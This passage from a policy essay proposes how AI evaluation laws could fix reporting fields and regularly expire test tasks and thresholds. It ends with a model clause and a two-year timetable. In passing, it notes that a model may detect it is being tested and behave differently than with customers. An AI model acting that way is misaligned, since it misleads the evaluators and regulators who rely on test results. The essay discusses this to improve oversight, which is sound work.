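| Purpose of the test and the threat it stands for | Fix | Every result needs it |
| Model version, safeguards and testing software | Fix | A change in any of them can change the score |
| Disclosure of elicitation | Fix | Readers can't interpret a low score without it |
| Minimum strength of elicitation | Expire | Better prompts and tools keep appearing |
| Uncertainty range | Fix the field, not the formula | Statistical methods are still improving |
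| Task set | Expire | Models saturate it or learn its answers |
| Scoring rule | Keep the same for the life of a task set | Otherwise the scores aren't comparable |
| Thresholds and pass marks | Expire with the task set | They have no meaning apart from it |

The protocol should not fix the formula for calculating uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that almost all evaluations report an uncertainty range. A standard calculation exists, but NIST tried newer statistical methods on results from 22 AI models and found that these methods often measure uncertainty more precisely. A law that required the standard calculation would keep developers from using the newer methods even when they are more precise.

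The fixed part should also include a test plan written in advance. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts a practice from medicine, where researchers register a trial's methods before running it. An AI developer would record its goals, design and analysis beforehand, then document and justify any departure from them. This makes it harder to report only the tests that went well. It also lets a developer fix a broken test halfway through and be open about the change.

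### How the split compares with current guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of its main guidance on the subject, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and described the contents as "preliminary best practices". The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST asked commenters which of the practices were established and which were still emerging, which is almost the same as asking which parts of a protocol to keep fixed. The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so it fits on the fixed side of the table.

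The network's document builds on AI 800-2 and improves the split in one respect. It separates how testers judge answers, which should always be the same for every model, from how they get the model to produce them, which depends on the test's purpose. If the purpose is to find out the best a model can do, giving every model an identical prompt may be unfair to some. A law should therefore fix the scoring within a task set but let testers adapt their prompts if they disclose them.

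Its advice on elicitation is also specific enough to put in a reporting form. Testers should try out prompts on a handful of questions, adjust them on 70% to 80% of the rest, and take the final score only from the remaining 20% to 30%. If they score the model on the same questions they used to adjust the prompts, they may choose a prompt that happens to suit those questions and overstate the model's ability. The percentages are a rule of thumb, so the form should ask how the developer divided the questions rather than require a particular split.

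Fixed fields also need occasional review. The network asks testers to report signs that a model detects it is being tested, since it may then behave differently than it would with customers. A form drafted in 2020 would probably not have included this. ISED favours reporting templates but warns that "overly rigid approaches risk encouraging gaming".

The larger gap is that the network's document covers only automated evaluations. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do something they couldn't do otherwise. These tests matter most under the European, Californian and New York laws. A drafter can borrow the reporting fields from this guidance but will have to find the test tasks elsewhere.

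International standards work is at a similar stage. In 2025 NIST began preparing an early draft of a standard on AI testing, intended as an overall framework to fit around present and future ISO standards. It asked reviewers to identify anything in the outline that was "not ready for standardization". In Europe, the Code of Practice requires validity and reproducibility but names no tasks, so it resembles a protocol with only the fixed part and not the part that expires. China has specified more of the expiring part, but it put the pass marks in a dated national standard while the questions change monthly.

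Some newer guidance moves away from shared tests. A NIST draft from August offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits a hospital choosing software for its own wards, but is less useful to a regulator who has to compare several developers.

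### The guidance that NIST tried out and never reported on

NIST has already learned from a trial run of its risk guidance for generative AI. In October 2024, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, dozens of researchers used the guidance to organise two days of attacks on several AI systems, including one built on Meta's Llama model. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the researchers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and had also found some of the guidance's risk categories too loosely defined to be useful in practice.

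Two days of red-teaming can show that two testers understand a category differently, which is worth learning before many reports depend on that category. It can't validate the protocol, because it doesn't show whether another group would get the same answers.

NIST never published the findings. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld them to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The following July, the new administration's AI plan called for the same kind of red-teaming.

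Publication of trial results should not depend on an official's discretion. A law can set a publication date and allow redactions for security. Otherwise, the people who discover a fault in the guidance may be the only ones who know about it when the next edition comes out.

### Who should hold the power to revise

A regulator has the authority to revise a test and require firms to use the new version. But it can also leave a revision unfinished, as the FDA has with its short list and the EPA has with its earplug rule. Standards bodies have more expertise, but they can be slow too, as the IEEE was with its phone test. Slow votes are acceptable for reporting fields, which should rarely change, but a committee that meets a few times a year would struggle to replace a cyber test every six months.

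Developers could revise tests fastest, since they see new models first and already have the staff, but they also have the most to gain from an easy test. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how awkward it is to judge a company by a rule it wrote.

Independent evaluators have revised their tests fastest. METR replaced part of its task set about ten months after first publishing the method, and AISI built several harder networks between April and December. But METR has no legal powers and depends on access that developers can withdraw. AISI is part of the UK government, which may not want another country's law to depend on its timetable.

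*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would combine some of these strengths. It would be modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the companies they audited.

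A similar division would work for test protocols. An independent testing body would write the tasks and run the trials, and a government agency would approve each version and its threshold. Developers could comment in public and report faults, but would not vote. The legislature itself should decide what happens to a company whose model crosses a threshold.

Europe's on-road test shows why that last decision needs protecting. The Commission had proposed a multiple of 1.6 for the first binding phase, but national governments agreed on 2.1 in a technical committee. The number looked like a technical detail, but it let new diesels legally emit more than twice the pollution limit on the road. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 a court ruled that the Commission had no power to loosen the limit in this way. A higher court threw out that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right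 to bring the case.

### The price of frequent revision

Frequent revision will be expensive, mostly because experts must be paid to do the tasks so that they can be timed. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If a testing body had three experts complete each of 30 eight-hour tasks, the work would take 720 hours. If models improve tenfold in a year and the next set needs 80-hour tasks, it would take 7,200 hours.

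One way to limit the cost is to use fewer tests that require timing how long people take. A test on a practice network gives a useful result without human times, because the model either breaks in or doesn't. Such a test is also cheap to run. AISI put the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on its hardest network at $168, although building the network must have cost far more.

Developers will object to a protocol that keeps changing, and the objection is reasonable if a threshold changes the week before a release. A company should be able to rely on the version in force when it began testing, as long as the results don't stay valid for too long. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should lapse automatically when an assumption behind them no longer holds, such as when the developer changes the model. This rule would also stop a company from testing early under an easy version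 and releasing a much stronger model a year later.

ISED recommends withholding a large share of each test set to limit contamination. NIST's new evaluation programme keeps its test data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But keeping tasks secret can also conceal mistakes in them, as with the classified US benchmark.

Hiding the tasks may not even make scores more accurate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Private test sets brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast, and customer satisfaction isn't the same as safety. The result is still a reason not to assume that a test is valid because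 it is secret.

Expiry helps because publishing a retired task does much less damage to the test. A testing body can keep the current set of tasks private and release the old one, so that outsiders can check what the last round of scores measured. The body would still have to withhold anything that would help someone build a weapon, and a few tasks for comparing old models with new ones.

Regulatory capture is harder to deal with. If a test changes every six months, an interested company gets two chances a year to weaken it, and few journalists or charities can follow every revision. Running the old and new versions on the same models can reveal a change that makes the test easier. If the same five models all do better on version 3 than on version 2, the agency should have to explain why.

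### A model clause

The clause below puts these devices together. "The agency" is the regulator, and "the testing body" is independent of both the agency and developers.

1. **Reports.** For each test, a developer must report the threat it stands for, the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the version of the test and its software, the elicitation, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, and the result with its range of uncertainty. It must report every departure from its written test plan. If it ran no test for a listed threat, it must state this.
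2. **Schedule.** The agency must publish a schedule of required tests. Each entry must give a version number, any threshold, and an end date no more than six months after the version takes effect, or twelve months for studies with human participants. Bug fixes take effect on publication.
3. **Parallel running.** In the two months before an end date, the testing body must run the old and new versions on at least five models, including one released more than a year earlier, and the agency must publish both sets of results. Developers must keep models available for this purpose for two years after withdrawing them.
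4. **Thresholds.** A threshold has legal effect only after three laboratories have tested the same model and the agency has published how far their results differed. It ends with its version.
5. **Saturation.** If a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a test, the testing body must begin a harder version at once. The model's result stands.
6. **Expiry.** If a version ends without a replacement, developers must keep reporting under paragraph 1, using tests that they choose and justify. They may not cite new results from the expired version as evidence that a model is safe. The agency may extend a version once, by up to 90 days, and must publish its reasons.
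7. **Retired tasks.** The agency must publish a version's tasks within six months of its end, except any that would help someone cause serious harm or that the testing body needs for later comparisons.

Paragraph 6 matters most, because regulators often miss deadlines. If a test expires before it is replaced, the reports continue, but nobody can use the old test to claim that a new model is safe. If the expired test stayed fully in force, the agency could put off replacing it and practice would freeze. If the reporting duty expired with the test, a company that disliked the test would have a reason to delay its replacement. The clause is somewhat unfair to developers, who would have to do extra work because the agency was late, but they would usually be better placed than the public to complain about the delay.

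Paragraph 5 covers dangerous-capability tests that every model passes. If every model can break into a practice network, the test no longer shows which model is better at it, but a pass is still evidence of a dangerous capability. That is a reason to keep the test, which wouldn't apply to a school exam that every model passes.

### A two-year timetable

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Developers start filing the fixed fields, using their own tests. No result carries a penalty. |
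| 1–3 | The agency compares the first reports and asks about missing tests. The testing body chooses candidate tasks. |
| 4–5 | Three laboratories run the candidates on the same models. A two-day exercise checks whether testers understand the categories in the same way. |
| 6 | The agency publishes the trial results. Version 1 takes effect for reporting only. |
| 10–11 | The testing body runs versions 1 and 2 side by side. |
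| 12 | Version 2 replaces version 1. Thresholds take effect for tests on which the laboratories agreed closely enough. |
| 16–17 | The testing body runs versions 2 and 3 side by side. |
| 18 | Version 3 takes effect. The agency publishes the tasks from version 1 that are safe to release. |
| 22–23 | The testing body runs versions 3 and 4 side by side. |
| 24 | Version 4 takes effect. The agency reviews the fixed fields and the length of the cycle. |

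This schedule is much faster than any of the regulators in the earlier cases managed, and some of it will probably slip. Cyber tests are the most likely to stay on schedule, since laboratories can copy a practice network and run it overnight. A study of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work takes months and needs volunteers, so it may have no threshold by month 12. In that case the agency should leave the threshold blank and keep collecting the reports.

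The six-month cycle is a guess based on how fast models were improving in late 2026. If the doubling time returned to the seven months that METR first measured, a yearly cycle would allow about as much growth between versions as the six-month cycle does at the late-2026 pace, at roughly half the cost. If progress sped up further, new task sets might not be ready in time, and the agency would have to rely more on paragraph 5 than on the fixed schedule.
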